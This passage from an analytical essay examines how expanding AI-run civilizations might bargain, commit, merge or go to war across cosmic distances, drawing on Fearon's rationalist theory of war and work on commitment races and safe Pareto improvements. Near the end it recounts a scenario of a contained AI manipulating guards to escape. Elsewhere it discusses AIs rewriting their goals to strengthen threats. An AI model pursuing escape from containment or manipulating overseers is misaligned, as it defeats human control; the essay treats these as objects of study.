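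Two civilizations also could not merge all at once. Every colony could receive a design as a message, check it and build its own copy, but news from the border could take hundreds of millions of years to reach the centre. Until it arrived, part of each civilization would still be pursuing its original goal. Copies of a single paperclip maximizer might all accept the merger for the same reasons, but if a civilization was loosely organized, or an AI's copies had diverged, colonies in the interior might refuse a merger already made at the border.

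In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai notes that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it seemingly can't merge with an AI that doesn't. This safeguard keeps an AI loyal to its makers, but it might prevent a human-led expansion from merging with a neighbour, the deepest kind of deal.

### What a treaty needs when signals take millions of years

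Most agreements would have to hold without a merger. Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, from June 2026, presents a model that covers disputes over the settlement of space. Each AI chooses a program that determines what it demands, what it accepts and what it does if talks fail, and the program can depend on what the other AI has chosen. Bargaining proper starts only when each knows which program the other has committed to. Between border galaxies 8 million light-years apart, that takes at least 8 million years from the later choice. During the wait, both sides could each lock in a demand for 60 per cent, as the Center on Long-Term Risk warns. DiGiovanni does not assume that the two will settle on Nash's solution or any other equilibrium.

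Early programs that responded to each other's code were brittle, according to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), because they cooperated only with exact copies of themselves. Two AIs of independent origin would share no code, so they would have to rely on later methods, in which each program reasons about what the other will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models play games by submitting programs that their opponents could read. Some of the programs cooperated and others were deceptive, so making a program readable does not rule out deception.

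A treaty also has to ban things that the other side can detect in time to respond. Projectiles can be seen long before they arrive, but a laser beam gives no warning, so a promise not to fire lasers is worth little. The treaty would instead have to ban building the huge apertures that focus them. At a wavelength of one micron, a telescope about 900 kilometres across could just make out an aperture 10¹¹ metres wide at that distance, but it might not be able to tell a weapon from a solar collector.

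Inspectors stationed nearby could tell the difference. A machine 1,000 light-years from a suspicious site would learn of a breach within about 1,000 years, and if it shared control of the weapons there, it could disable them without waiting for instructions from home. But a defender that admits an inspector is letting in a foreign machine that could be hiding a replicator, so each side would want to inspect the other's inspectors first.

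Any court would be too far away to consult, so the agreement would have to be enforced automatically. There is a little experimental evidence on such contracts. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which six language models, mostly from 2025, played a board game against copies of themselves. The players had to cross coloured squares and often needed each other's chips to finish. Contracts that a program enforced automatically raised their joint score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79 per cent of the time with these contracts, 61 per cent without any, and 46 per cent with contracts in ordinary language that a separate model interpreted. The ordinary-language contracts apparently did worse because players relied on them and stopped making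 the other trades they needed.

When one player could finish alone, automatic contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent but did not significantly change the stronger player's. A stronger civilization might bargain harder than these models did. Wyse and colleagues also caution that rigid contracts may do worse when the parties can't foresee every outcome, and a treaty meant to last billions of years would face many outcomes that neither side foresaw.

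Deterrence would also stop working eventually, because cosmic expansion will carry most neighbouring galaxies out of each other's reach. Shortly before that happens, one side could launch an attack that would reach the other, but any fleet sent in reply would not reach the attacker. A treaty that relied on the threat of retaliation would fail at that point, so the two sides would have to dismantle their long-range weapons, under inspection, while each could still punish the other for cheating.

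## The view that bargaining can break down

Wars happen even though there is nearly always a division that both sides prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders who count the costs would still fight. He argues that neither the lack of a world government nor the winner's gains can explain this, because the two sides could still agree beforehand on roughly what the war would decide and avoid the losses. He finds that such an agreement could fail if the sides hide information from each other, cannot bind themselves to a deal, or cannot divide what they are fighting over.

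Fearon uses game theory and illustrates his argument with wars between states. The argument doesn't depend on the parties being human, so it should also apply to two AIs, but we can't tell from human wars how often bargaining between AIs would break down in these ways.

### When each side expects to win

A and B again dispute a region worth 100, and war would cost each of them 15. A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, so it expects 80 − 15 = 65 from fighting and will accept no less. B thinks A's chance is only 0.4, so it expects 60 − 15 = 45 from fighting and will offer A at most 55, which means no division satisfies both. There is no bargaining range whenever the gap between the two estimates (here 40 percentage points) exceeds the combined cost of war as a share of the prize (here 30 percent).

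Two perfectly rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate. Fearon therefore traces the disagreement to secrets, and asks why the two sides wouldn't share them. One answer is that each side gains by seeming stronger or more determined than it is, so the other has little reason to believe its claims. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that "some blustering in St. Petersburg" was certain.

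A state can also lose its strength by proving it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but it couldn't explain how it planned to win without making victory less likely. Lindsey (2018), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that weak states as well as strong ones have a motive to keep such information secret, because an uninformed opponent may choose the wrong strategy.

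Two galaxy-scale civilizations could each estimate the other's total industry from its waste heat, so neither could bluff much about its size. But in Millidge's scenario, the defence depends on habitats that move unpredictably and on cold, silent spare weapons in obscure orbits. A defender that revealed these to prove its strength would also help the attacker aim.

War can also start when the two sides agree about the odds. Suppose both know that A would win with probability 0.6, but A knows only that the damage war would do to B is between 0 and 30, with every value equally likely. A makes one demand, and B either accepts or fights. If A demands 60, B always accepts. If A demands 67.5, B fights whenever the damage would be below 7.5, which happens a quarter of the time. A then averages about 61.9, so it does better by risking war than by demanding 60.

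Asking B how much a war would harm it doesn't help, since B would always claim that the harm would be small. Fearon shows that a signal is informative only if a less determined side would be unwilling to send it, and the usual examples of such signals, such as mobilizing troops, can themselves make war more likely.

He notes that rational leaders should lower their estimate of winning when the other side refuses to back down, but he knows of no clear case in which leaders did so. Mistakes in reasoning may therefore cause more human disagreements about strength than secrets do. Mature AIs would presumably make fewer such mistakes, though they might still start from different assumptions, since neither would have seen a war between galaxies.

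### When one side would later break the deal

A side that expects to grow relatively weaker may fight now even if both sides know everything. Suppose the region will yield 10 of its 100 units of value soon and the other 90 later, and each side loses 15 by fighting. B would win a war today with probability 0.7, but A is growing, and B's chance will later fall to 0.2. Fighting today is worth 70 − 15 = 55 to B. If B waits, A can offer it the whole early yield of 10, but later A will need to give B only what a war would then be worth to it, which is 0.2 × 90 − 15 = 3. Waiting brings B at most 13, so B attacks. A expects only 15 from that war, so both would have preferred a permanent split that gave B 60. They can't agree on that split because A can't commit to not demanding more once it is stronger. As Fearon points out, B may attack even if it doesn't expect A to attack later, because it expects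 to have to accept a much worse peace.

In his general model, the two sides divide the prize anew in every period. B attacks when

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2$$

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after it grows, c_B is B's cost of war, and δ is how much each side values the next period relative to the present one. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero. A very patient side would therefore fight over almost any sudden and lasting loss of strength, and an AI that planned for billions of years would be very patient.

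Technological maturity would remove the most familiar cause of such shifts, since neither side would be about to invent a better weapon. Newly settled galaxies would still grow stronger, and an established neighbour might want to strike before they did. Distance affects whether it could strike in time. If the two galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, beams fired in response to the settlers' arrival can't reach them until five million years after they arrive, and settlers who disperse by then are safe. In Olson's scenario, where a civilization needs 100 million years to make full use of a galaxy, the neighbour has plenty of time to strike.

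A growing side can sometimes prevent the attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European custom of "compensation" this way. Under that custom, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

Large advantages from striking first cause a related problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and A wins a war with probability 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does. If war costs each side 15, A needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking, and B needs at least 45. These add up to more than 100, so no division satisfies both, even though neither is wrong about anything. Repeated dealings don't help if the victim of the first betrayal doesn't survive it. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages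 on Earth have often been this large, and thinks they mostly narrow the range of deals both sides would accept and make other problems worse. Laser beams that arrive without warning would increase the advantage of striking first, though dispersed habitats would reduce it by making the target more likely to survive.

A concession can also weaken the side that makes it. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Fearon finds that this problem leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer causes a sudden jump in military strength. Most transfers in space could be very small, because a civilization could hand over one star at a time. The exception is the first star inside a galaxy. From there, a foreign power could aim at targets thousands of light-years away instead of millions, so a defender might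 fight to keep that star but care much less about losing the next one.

### Stakes that neither side can divide

Fearon considers indivisible stakes a possible but weak cause of war. A dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War, but in principle the two candidates could have taken turns. Side payments can also compensate the party that goes without an indivisible stake, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

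Galaxies are easy to divide, since each contains billions of stars. Bargaining is difficult mostly when one side wants something to be true everywhere or nowhere. Dividing territory with an AI that makes staples wouldn't satisfy an AI that wants no staples to exist anywhere. A civilization worried about vacuum decay may want to control every experiment that could trigger it. A goal might also concern a particular place, such as the world where one side originated.

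A lottery could settle any of these with smaller losses than a war, but the loser has to accept the result. Suppose A wins the draw in a dispute worth 100. B gets nothing if it complies. If it fights, it has a 40 per cent chance of winning and suffers losses of 15, so its expected gain is 25. B will therefore fight unless it has already given up the means to do so. The problem with indivisible stakes is thus also the difficulty of keeping a deal.

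*The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, adds the resources spent on maintaining an armed peace to the list of rational causes of war. Suppose that guarding the border forever would use up 20 units of each side's resources, and that the winner of a war could disarm. If A expects 45 from fighting and B expects 25, they expect 70 in total. An armed peace leaves only 60 of the original 100 to share, so no division gives both sides as much as they expect from war. A verified agreement to disarm would solve this. A winner with other neighbours would still have to stay armed, so it would save much less by fighting.

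### What greater intelligence would change

The Center on Long-Term Risk has examined whether highly capable AIs would escape these problems. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) defines a conflict as costly if all the parties would have preferred some other available outcome. It argues that AIs might fail to avoid a costly conflict, and that a conflict humans would find terrible might not be costly to the AIs at all. The second possibility depends on what the AIs want, so it is a separate problem from failed bargaining.

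Intelligence should help with some of Fearon's causes. An AI might be able to show a rival its code, or build a successor that could not break a promise. But being able to make unbreakable promises creates another problem.

### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other must swerve or crash. If both do this at the same moment, they crash. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that AIs could face the same incentive whenever they bargain. The side that commits first forces the other to adapt, so each has a reason to commit early, before it has thought much about the consequences.

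In the earlier case, both sides prefer any division that gives A between 45 and 75 to fighting. They settle on 60 for A if neither binds itself. If A binds itself, it insists on 74, and if B binds itself, it refuses to let A have more than 46.

| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 46, B gets 54 |
| **A binds itself** | A gets 74, B gets 26 | War: A gets 45, B gets 25 |

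A side that binds itself gains 14 if the other is flexible and loses only 1 if the other is also bound. Each side should therefore bind itself unless it is more than 93 per cent sure that the other already has. If neither can see the other's choice and both reason alike, in equilibrium each binds itself with probability 14/15, and they go to war about 87 per cent of the time. With milder demands of 65 for A and 45 for B, the same calculation gives war one time in nine. Harsher demands make war more likely because yielding to them is hardly better than fighting.

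Bargaining can break down even when both sides try to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by Nash's rule and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. When they meet years later, each sees the other's request as bullying. The two rules can differ by as little as 67 per cent against 62, but that is enough to start a war if neither AI can back down.

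Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AI might bind itself by rewriting its own goals to make its promises and threats more convincing. This works only if others can observe at least part of those goals.

Kokotajlo argues that even a very intelligent AI that sees the danger may bind itself while it is still less wise than it will become, because waiting benefits both sides together but leaves each one exposed. He doesn't claim that disaster is likely. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) was more optimistic, arguing that an AI could avoid being influenced by a rival's commitments if it made its own before simulating the rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument and claimed only that the method could stop a small overlap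 between the two sides' demands from escalating to disaster.

Others think an AI that never gives in to threats would receive none. In a discussion of its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk answers that this works only if the rival made its own commitment expecting the AI to hold firm. A rival that guessed wrong may already be bound by its commitment. Wrong guesses seem hard to rule out when the two sides have no shared history.

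### Whether distance makes the race worse

A commitment can influence only those who know about it. Two civilizations that start expanding at the same time first see each other at the same time, so neither can commit early enough to force the other to adapt. Each has also sent out its frontier with some policy towards strangers, perhaps one that an AI chose in its first century. If those policies can't be changed, both sides committed themselves before they knew the other existed, and neither can now change course to avoid a conflict.

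If the policies do allow changes, the frontiers have some time to talk. Suppose they first see each other when a gap g separates them, and each advances at a fraction v of light speed. By the time a message crosses, the gap has shrunk to

$$g\,\frac{1-v}{1+v}$$

If two civilizations' homes are 3 billion light-years apart and their frontiers move at half the speed of light, the frontiers are 1 billion light-years apart when the two sides first see each other. The gap shrinks to a third of its size in the time each message takes to cross it. After four messages, each answering the last, the gap is about 12 million light-years, not far above the usual distance between large galaxies. At 0.9 of light speed, the gap is about 158 million light-years when they first see each other and 8 million after a single message. Four messages might be enough to agree on a rule for dividing territory if both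 sides had prepared for it, but with one message a side can only announce a demand.

A clash is less likely when one side starts expanding before the other, but the later side ends up worse off. The earlier side can broadcast its demands when it launches, and the message may arrive before anyone at the other end can make a binding commitment. The later side then knows what it faces and can give way. But it might have a rule of ignoring such broadcasts, in which case the demand leads to war.

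Distance at least gives a civilization time to think, because while nobody can observe it, it gains nothing by binding itself this millennium instead of the next. But it may not realize it can wait, or it may send out probes that can't receive its later conclusions.

### Sharing secrets safely

The most direct remedy for private information is for both sides to reveal it. An AI might hesitate to reveal its secrets because the other side could learn them and reveal nothing in return. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study devices that reveal information only if the other side meets certain conditions. They prove that, under specified assumptions, agents with such devices can reach outcomes that waste nothing, without a mediator.

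Transparency would remove the disagreement in the first example, where A put its chance of winning at 0.8 and B put A's chance at 0.4. It would be harder to use in a real dispute between galaxies. A civilization can transmit its code, but that doesn't prove its machines run it. Revealing some secrets, such as the locations of habitats and hidden weapons, would also help whoever attacks, even if both sides revealed them. Greater transparency also makes commitments easier for a rival to see, which strengthens the incentive to commit first.

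### Conditional commitments

A promise that depends on the other side's promises is safer than a fixed demand. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that can renegotiate. Each program contains an ordinary bargaining strategy and a list of fallback outcomes. The programs first work out what would happen if both sides followed their ordinary strategies. If the result is wasteful, they compare their lists and choose an outcome that appears on both. If the lists don't overlap, they follow the ordinary strategies.

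In the paper's example, two people want to meet and each prefers a different time. If both insist, they never meet. A third time suits neither especially well, but both prefer it to not meeting, so programs that renegotiate can settle on it. Being willing to accept this fallback doesn't weaken either person's bargaining position, because the other person gets no more from it than they would have got by giving in.

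The same idea gives each side a minimum in a territorial dispute. Suppose A has bound itself to demand 70 and B refuses to let A have more than 50. War would leave A with 45 and B with 25. If the only peaceful outcomes under discussion are a 70–30 split, a 50–50 split, and the splits between them, A gets at least 50 and B at least 30 in any of them. Under the paper's assumptions, each side prefers a program that guarantees it at least that much. The two could therefore take 50 and 30 and leave the other 20 unused. This saves only a third of what the war would have destroyed, but neither side has to give in. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that their method can't always guarantee more.

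Each side must be able to read the other's program exactly, including what it would have done in other circumstances. Each must also believe that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The proof assumes that both sides choose their programs independently. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that unpublished work suggests the main argument doesn't depend on that assumption, but the Center hasn't yet checked the case in which one side moves first, which matters at a border where one civilization started long before the other.

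### Making failure less destructive

The fallback is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever strategies they started with. In the clearest example, the two sides bargain as they otherwise would, but if talks fail, they accept the result of a simulated war. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to single combat, where two champions fought in place of their armies. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the simulated war is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 45 and 25 for a real war.

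Changing what threats target would also help. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" the following year. An AI that wants paperclips could build a successor that shares this goal but objects very slightly more strongly to something harmless, such as an enemy arranging rocks in a certain pattern, than to losing paperclips. A rival trying to pressure the successor would then threaten to arrange rocks rather than to burn galaxies. If the two failed to agree and the rival carried out its threat, neither side would lose much.

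However, a side may bargain harder if it expects failure to be less destructive. It might demand 60 instead of 50 if it expected failure to lead only to a simulation. If its neighbour then refused to take part in the simulation, the higher demand would make a real war more likely. The Center is still working out which safeguards against this are necessary. Surrogate goals may also work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

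A simulated war also needs accurate information about both sides' forces, so secrets are still a problem. As with a lottery, both sides need a way to make the loser accept the result.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that others can check by watching what happens, including promises never to use certain weapons or tactics. Such promises reduce the need to know an opponent's motives, which are harder to check than conduct, particularly across millions of light-years. Something must still punish a broken promise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest courts or damage to reputation, but two civilizations with no other neighbours would have neither. Finding a helpful set of banned actions can also be hard. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

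The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely, because an early and careless commitment could rule out such improvements. That judgement seems fair. These methods could prevent much destruction between parties that prepared for them, but parties that had never met would have to prepare in compatible ways beforehand.

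### Goals that value the other's harm

All these remedies assume that both sides want to avoid the damage of war. If an AI values its rival's losses, a war that looks wasteful to an outsider may be worthwhile to the AI. This is one way a conflict could fail to be costly in Clifton and colleagues' sense.

A small extension of the bargaining example shows how much spite it takes to prevent a deal. Suppose A counts each unit that B ends up with as a loss of α units to itself, and B likewise counts each of A's units as a loss of β. With the same odds and costs as before, the range of 45 to 75 shrinks to between 55 and 65 if α and β are both 0.5, and disappears if both are 1. More generally, a peaceful division exists only if

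$$\alpha\beta < 1$$

So if only one side is spiteful, a deal is always possible, however strong the spite. The other side can give up enough territory to satisfy the spiteful side and still do better than in a war. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0, A demands at least 60 instead of 45, and B is willing to give up as much as 75.

Spite therefore strengthens a side's bargaining position as long as the other side doesn't share it. This gives an AI that can rewrite its goals a reason to make itself spiteful, as Miller and colleagues describe. If two AIs did this before they met, and each came to care more about the other's losses than its own gains, no division of territory could keep the peace.

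## What happens if one side is much stronger

Most of the peaceful forecasts depend on the two sides being roughly equal when they meet. Millidge's defender holds out against an attacker of about its own size, and Soares expects trade because he thinks both sides will have the best technology physics allows. A side that could win easily would have less reason to bargain or to stay within its border.

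### Why they might be equal

The main argument that the two sides would be equally strong is that their technology would have time to level off before they met. In an essay reprinted in his blog collection *Our Future*, Hanson guesses that an expanding civilization gets close to the best possible technology within a few million years, while hundreds of millions of years would probably pass before contact.

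A simple calculation shows how rarely one side would catch the other too early. Suppose the homes are a distance D apart in static space, both frontiers move at a fraction v of light speed, and maturity takes M years from the start of expansion. The later side has to start before its neighbour's frontier arrives. If its start is equally likely to fall at any time in that window, the chance that it is still immature at contact is

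$$\frac{2Mv}{D}$$

with D in light-years. For homes 800 million light-years apart and frontiers at half the speed of light, the chance is 0.6 per cent if maturity takes 5 million years, and 12.5 per cent if it takes 100 million.

Hanson and colleagues make the simplifying assumptions that every grabby civilization expands at the same constant speed and starts expanding within ten million years of its birth. Their model therefore can't be evidence that real civilizations would be equal. Even with these assumptions, the territories in the model differ in size by a factor of up to 300.

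### Newly settled galaxies

Two mature civilizations could still be very unequal in some places, because a probe carries the knowledge to build a galaxy-scale civilization but none of the industry. In *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), Millidge estimates that the build-up would take a few million to tens of millions of years for one galaxy, and a few hundred million for a group of galaxies.

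Near the border, both sides' galaxies are new, so both sides mostly share this weakness. But if two galaxies on opposite sides are 8 million light-years apart and the frontiers move at half the speed of light, one galaxy may have been settled up to 16 million years before the other. If a settlement takes 10 million years to reach full strength, the older one could already be there while the younger is still a few machines on an asteroid.

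The older galaxy can't exploit this quickly, because a beam fired as soon as it sees the settlers reaches them 16 million years after they land. By then, settlers who need 10 million years have finished, and those who need 30 million are about halfway. An invasion fleet at half the speed of light would arrive 24 million years after the landing.

The settlers are probably hardest to hit at the beginning. Millidge's probe has about a tonne of payload behind 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding, and it could land near any of a hundred billion stars. The dangerous period comes later, when their industry is large but still concentrated around stars. They could disperse earlier, but they would probably grow more slowly.

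### Slower expansion

Olson also gives both sides the same speed. If one is slower, perhaps because it carries living passengers or settles each system thoroughly before moving on, a faster neighbour can get behind it and close off its retreat. When both start today, this happens if

$$v_1 - v_2 > \frac{D}{X}$$

where v₁ and v₂ are the two speeds as fractions of light speed, D is the co-moving distance between the homes, and X is the 16.7 billion light-years that light can still cover. The faster frontier has to make up the distance D before cosmic expansion stops it. With homes 3 billion light-years apart, that takes a difference of about 0.18 of light speed. With homes 800 million light-years apart, about 0.05 is enough.

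Suppose the two sides start 3 billion light-years apart and expand at 0.5 and 0.25 times the speed of light. The border is a sphere 2 billion light-years in radius around the slower side, which gets 11 per cent of the volume it could have filled alone. The faster side gets about 70 times as much territory as the slower one. It can also choose where to attack, while the slower side has to guard every direction.

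### A civilization without superintelligence

Soares considers a humanity that never builds superintelligence, though he doesn't find this plausible. He gives a 50 per cent chance that evolved aliens would eventually overrun it, 30 per cent that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and 20 per cent that humans would keep control of their region. The split between aliens and AIs roughly matches his guess that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He presents all these numbers as off-the-cuff guesses with no model behind them.

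He is pessimistic because human brains hold fewer than ten items in working memory, whereas a superintelligence might attend to millions of complex thoughts at once. That gap would matter a great deal for recognizing decoys or hunting replicators, but less for moving habitats at random. Soares also thinks that enormous numbers of ordinary minds, given enough time, could do much of the work of a superintelligence "the long way". He is writing about how to make the future good, but the same could be true of military research. The odds of 4 to 1 therefore seem too pessimistic for a civilization that has spread across many galaxies and had hundreds of millions of years to prepare, though they may be too optimistic for one still living around a few stars.

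### If technology never stops improving

The two sides would also be unequal if strength had no ceiling for the later side to reach. If their homes are 800 million light-years apart and their frontiers move at half the speed of light, the earlier side's head start would average 800 million years, again assuming the later side is equally likely to start at any time before the earlier side's frontier reaches its home.

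This lead is smaller at the border because news from home travels only at light speed. A frontier that has travelled for a time t has received only the news that left home by time (1 − v)t. The earlier side's lead in research received from home is therefore (1 − v) times its head start, or 400 million years in this case. Frontier colonies can do their own research, but they also start later.

The two sides might instead stop their research at different levels. An AI that feared changing its own goals could freeze its designs early and then meet a neighbour that had continued its research. In *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, Millidge estimates that stars turn only about 0.1 per cent of their mass into energy a civilization could capture, while feeding matter to fast-spinning black holes might yield 30 to 40 per cent. By these estimates, a civilization that had mastered the second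 method would get 300 to 400 times as much energy from the same galaxy.

Attacking might be risky even for a much stronger side. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) uses a simplified model of interstellar attack and retaliation to illustrate the difficulties an attacker faces. One difficulty is finding everything that could retaliate. Suppose the weaker side has 1,000 hidden bases. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, ten survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is about 1 in 23,000. If the chance for each base is 99.99 per cent, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 90 per cent. A big enough advantage could therefore make a first strike fairly safe, and a much larger civilization could also absorb more damage from whatever survived.

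### Conquest and surrender

How a stronger civilization treats a weaker one depends on its motives as well as its strength. *Brane Worlds, the Subanthropic Principle and the Undetectability Conjecture* predicts that aggressive civilizations would exploit or annihilate less advanced ones. It predicts that others would raise a neighbour towards their own level if the gap is modest, but calls it naive to expect them to integrate a very primitive one. These are opinions about advanced civilizations in general. An AI with no regard for its neighbour could behave like the aggressive ones without being hostile.

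Conquest would probably preserve the least of the weaker civilization. A conqueror that wants only matter has no use for the population, but it may want the records. In *Non-Grabby Legacies*, another essay in *Our Future*, Hanson argues that expanding civilizations will devote a lot of resources to studying any others they find, because these are their main evidence about the rivals they have yet to meet. He is writing about civilizations that never expanded, but one that had expanded would presumably be even more informative.

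The conqueror's curiosity might not protect the population for long, since the conqueror could copy what it needed and discard the rest. Hanson suggests that people might mix the information strangers want with the information that specifies their own minds, so that the easiest way to read the wanted information is to revive the person. But he warns that if many people try this, they will underbid one another, and someone who asks for a day of life will beat someone who asks for a week.

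The weaker side, B, could preserve more by surrendering than by fighting, because surrender spares the stronger side, A, the losses of a war. The size of those losses also limits what B can ask for. If A has a 99 per cent chance of winning a region worth 100 and would lose 2 by fighting, it will demand at least 97, so B can keep no more than 3. If the region had 100,000 equally valuable galaxies, B could keep up to 3,000 of them, with their populations intact. But B's share is safe only while A would still suffer significant losses by taking it. If B hands over its weapons, A can take the rest with almost no losses, unless something else binds A to the terms.

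A stronger side might not spare a reserve just because it is small. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about Earth in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. A superintelligence that had enclosed the Sun would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy by leaving Earth its sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, which he would refuse. A reserve of one galaxy in a territory of 1.7 million would be a share more than a thousand times larger. A stronger side with even a slight regard for its neighbour might still agree to leave the reserve alone, but a paperclip maximizer has no such regard.

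### Subversion by message

A stronger side might not need an army if a message could take over its neighbour's computers or change its neighbour's decisions. Hanson guesses that mature civilizations would be fairly immune to this because their technology is already near the maximum. Presumably the sender would know no trick the receiver didn't. He also doubts that more advanced civilizations often conquer less advanced ones this way.

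*Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) argues that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty. Readers can examine plain text or a simple image on paper, but anything much more complicated needs a computer, which may run the sender's code. Even a typesetting language for equations can express any program, and a compressed message may include its own instructions for unpacking.

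They imagine humans running an AI from such a message on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10 per cent more computing power, or bargains with a guard whose daughter is dying. They argue that if the AI has some chance of escaping in every period, it will eventually get out. They still strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large.

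Much of this story relies on human weaknesses that a mature AI might not have, but the problem with foreign code is more general. Two AIs that bargain by reading each other's programs, or inspect a design for a joint successor, have to examine complicated software from a possible enemy. A weaker side that refused to examine any such software would be safer from subversion but would lose many of the deals that might save it.

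The risk also depends on how similar the recipients are. If each of 100,000 galaxies independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being subverted by a message, the chance that at least one would be is about 10 per cent. If they all ran copies of the same AI, a message that worked on one would probably work on nearly all of them. Subversion could change only a civilization's goals, leaving its population, industry and records intact.

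### Merger on unequal terms

A voluntary merger would create a joint successor whose goal gives some weight to the weaker side's values. Nobody would have to defend those values by force, because the successor would pursue them as part of its own goal.

It is difficult to decide how much weight each side's goals should get. In *Gains from trade*, a post subtitled "Slug versus Galaxy", Stuart Armstrong recalls a project at the Future of Humanity Institute to find a single way of settling negotiations or merging moral theories. Maximizing a weighted sum of the parties' goals seemed right, but every way of choosing the weights had problems, and he calls the one with the most good properties "a very silly one".

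A separate essay, *Gains from trade through compromise*, applies Nash's rule to rivals whose power is split evenly or 80–20. To see the effect of a wider gap, suppose there are 100 galaxies, and that sharing a galaxy gives each side 90 per cent of the value of having it alone. If the two sides would otherwise divide the galaxies 80–20, they share all of them under Nash's rule, and each gets the equivalent of 90. If they would otherwise divide them 99–1, sharing every galaxy would leave the stronger side worse off. Under the rule, the stronger side then keeps about 94 galaxies to itself and shares the other six or so, which gives the weaker side the equivalent of 5 instead of 1.

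Even a very weak side can gain from merging if the two goals are compatible, but it has to check that the successor has the agreed goal. Dai's suggestion that both sides watch the successor being built suits sides of similar ability, because a much less capable side might watch every step and still miss a hidden flaw.

### Living in the same space

Two civilizations could also occupy the same galaxies without either absorbing the other. A philosophy paper comparing Hanson's argument about our early date to the Doomsday argument suggests that fast expanders might prefer this. A civilization that wants to expand forever will eventually reach space that others have settled, and can then try to eliminate them or live among them. Only living among them can benefit both sides. The civilizations that spread furthest may therefore be those that planned from the start to share, at least with neighbours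 that signalled the same intention.

Such civilizations would have reasons to leave the regions they reach mostly unchanged. Drastic changes might make a region useless to others. Visible construction would reveal resources, help enemies prepare and suggest that the builder meant to keep everything for itself. Fast expansion may not require such construction, because small probes could run on fusion fuel from planets or the solar wind, and building collectors around stars takes time. The philosophers add that these civilizations might even let new ones arise, since independent minds could find new solutions to shared problems. The philosophers call their reasons highly speculative.

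The argument applies to some goals much better than others. A civilization that expands out of curiosity, or an AI that only wants early warning of threats to its vault, could settle in a neighbour's galaxy and use almost nothing. A paperclip maximizer would make fewer paperclips if it left matter alone. Hanson allows that rare civilizations might expand quietly to preserve nature, and expects them to have little reason to fight one another. When a quiet civilization meets a grabby one, he expects their abilities to be so unequal that there would hardly be a war.

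In a talk about the long-term future, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that "locust-like" value systems, which pursue growth and power for their own sake, might outcompete gentler ones. Even if sharing worked well among those who practised it, a few locusts could take the space the sharers left unused. One commenter guesses that taking no precautions against locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value, and thinks serious precautions would be necessary unless defence had a large enough advantage in space combat.

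A defender that shares its galaxy also loses the protection of millions of light-years of distance. Millidge's cautious defender destroys any unexplained replicator it finds, and it may have trouble telling a harmless settler from the start of an invasion. Sharing therefore seems most likely between civilizations that need little matter and can show each other what their machines are doing.

### Evidence that would bear on equality

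If astronomers ever saw an expanding civilization, they could estimate how long its newly reached galaxies stay weak. Galaxies just behind the frontier would be only partly built up, and the depth of that layer divided by the expansion speed gives the build-up time. At half the speed of light, a layer 5 million light-years deep would mean a build-up time of about 10 million years. If astronomers saw several such civilizations, they could also test whether all of them expand at the same speed.

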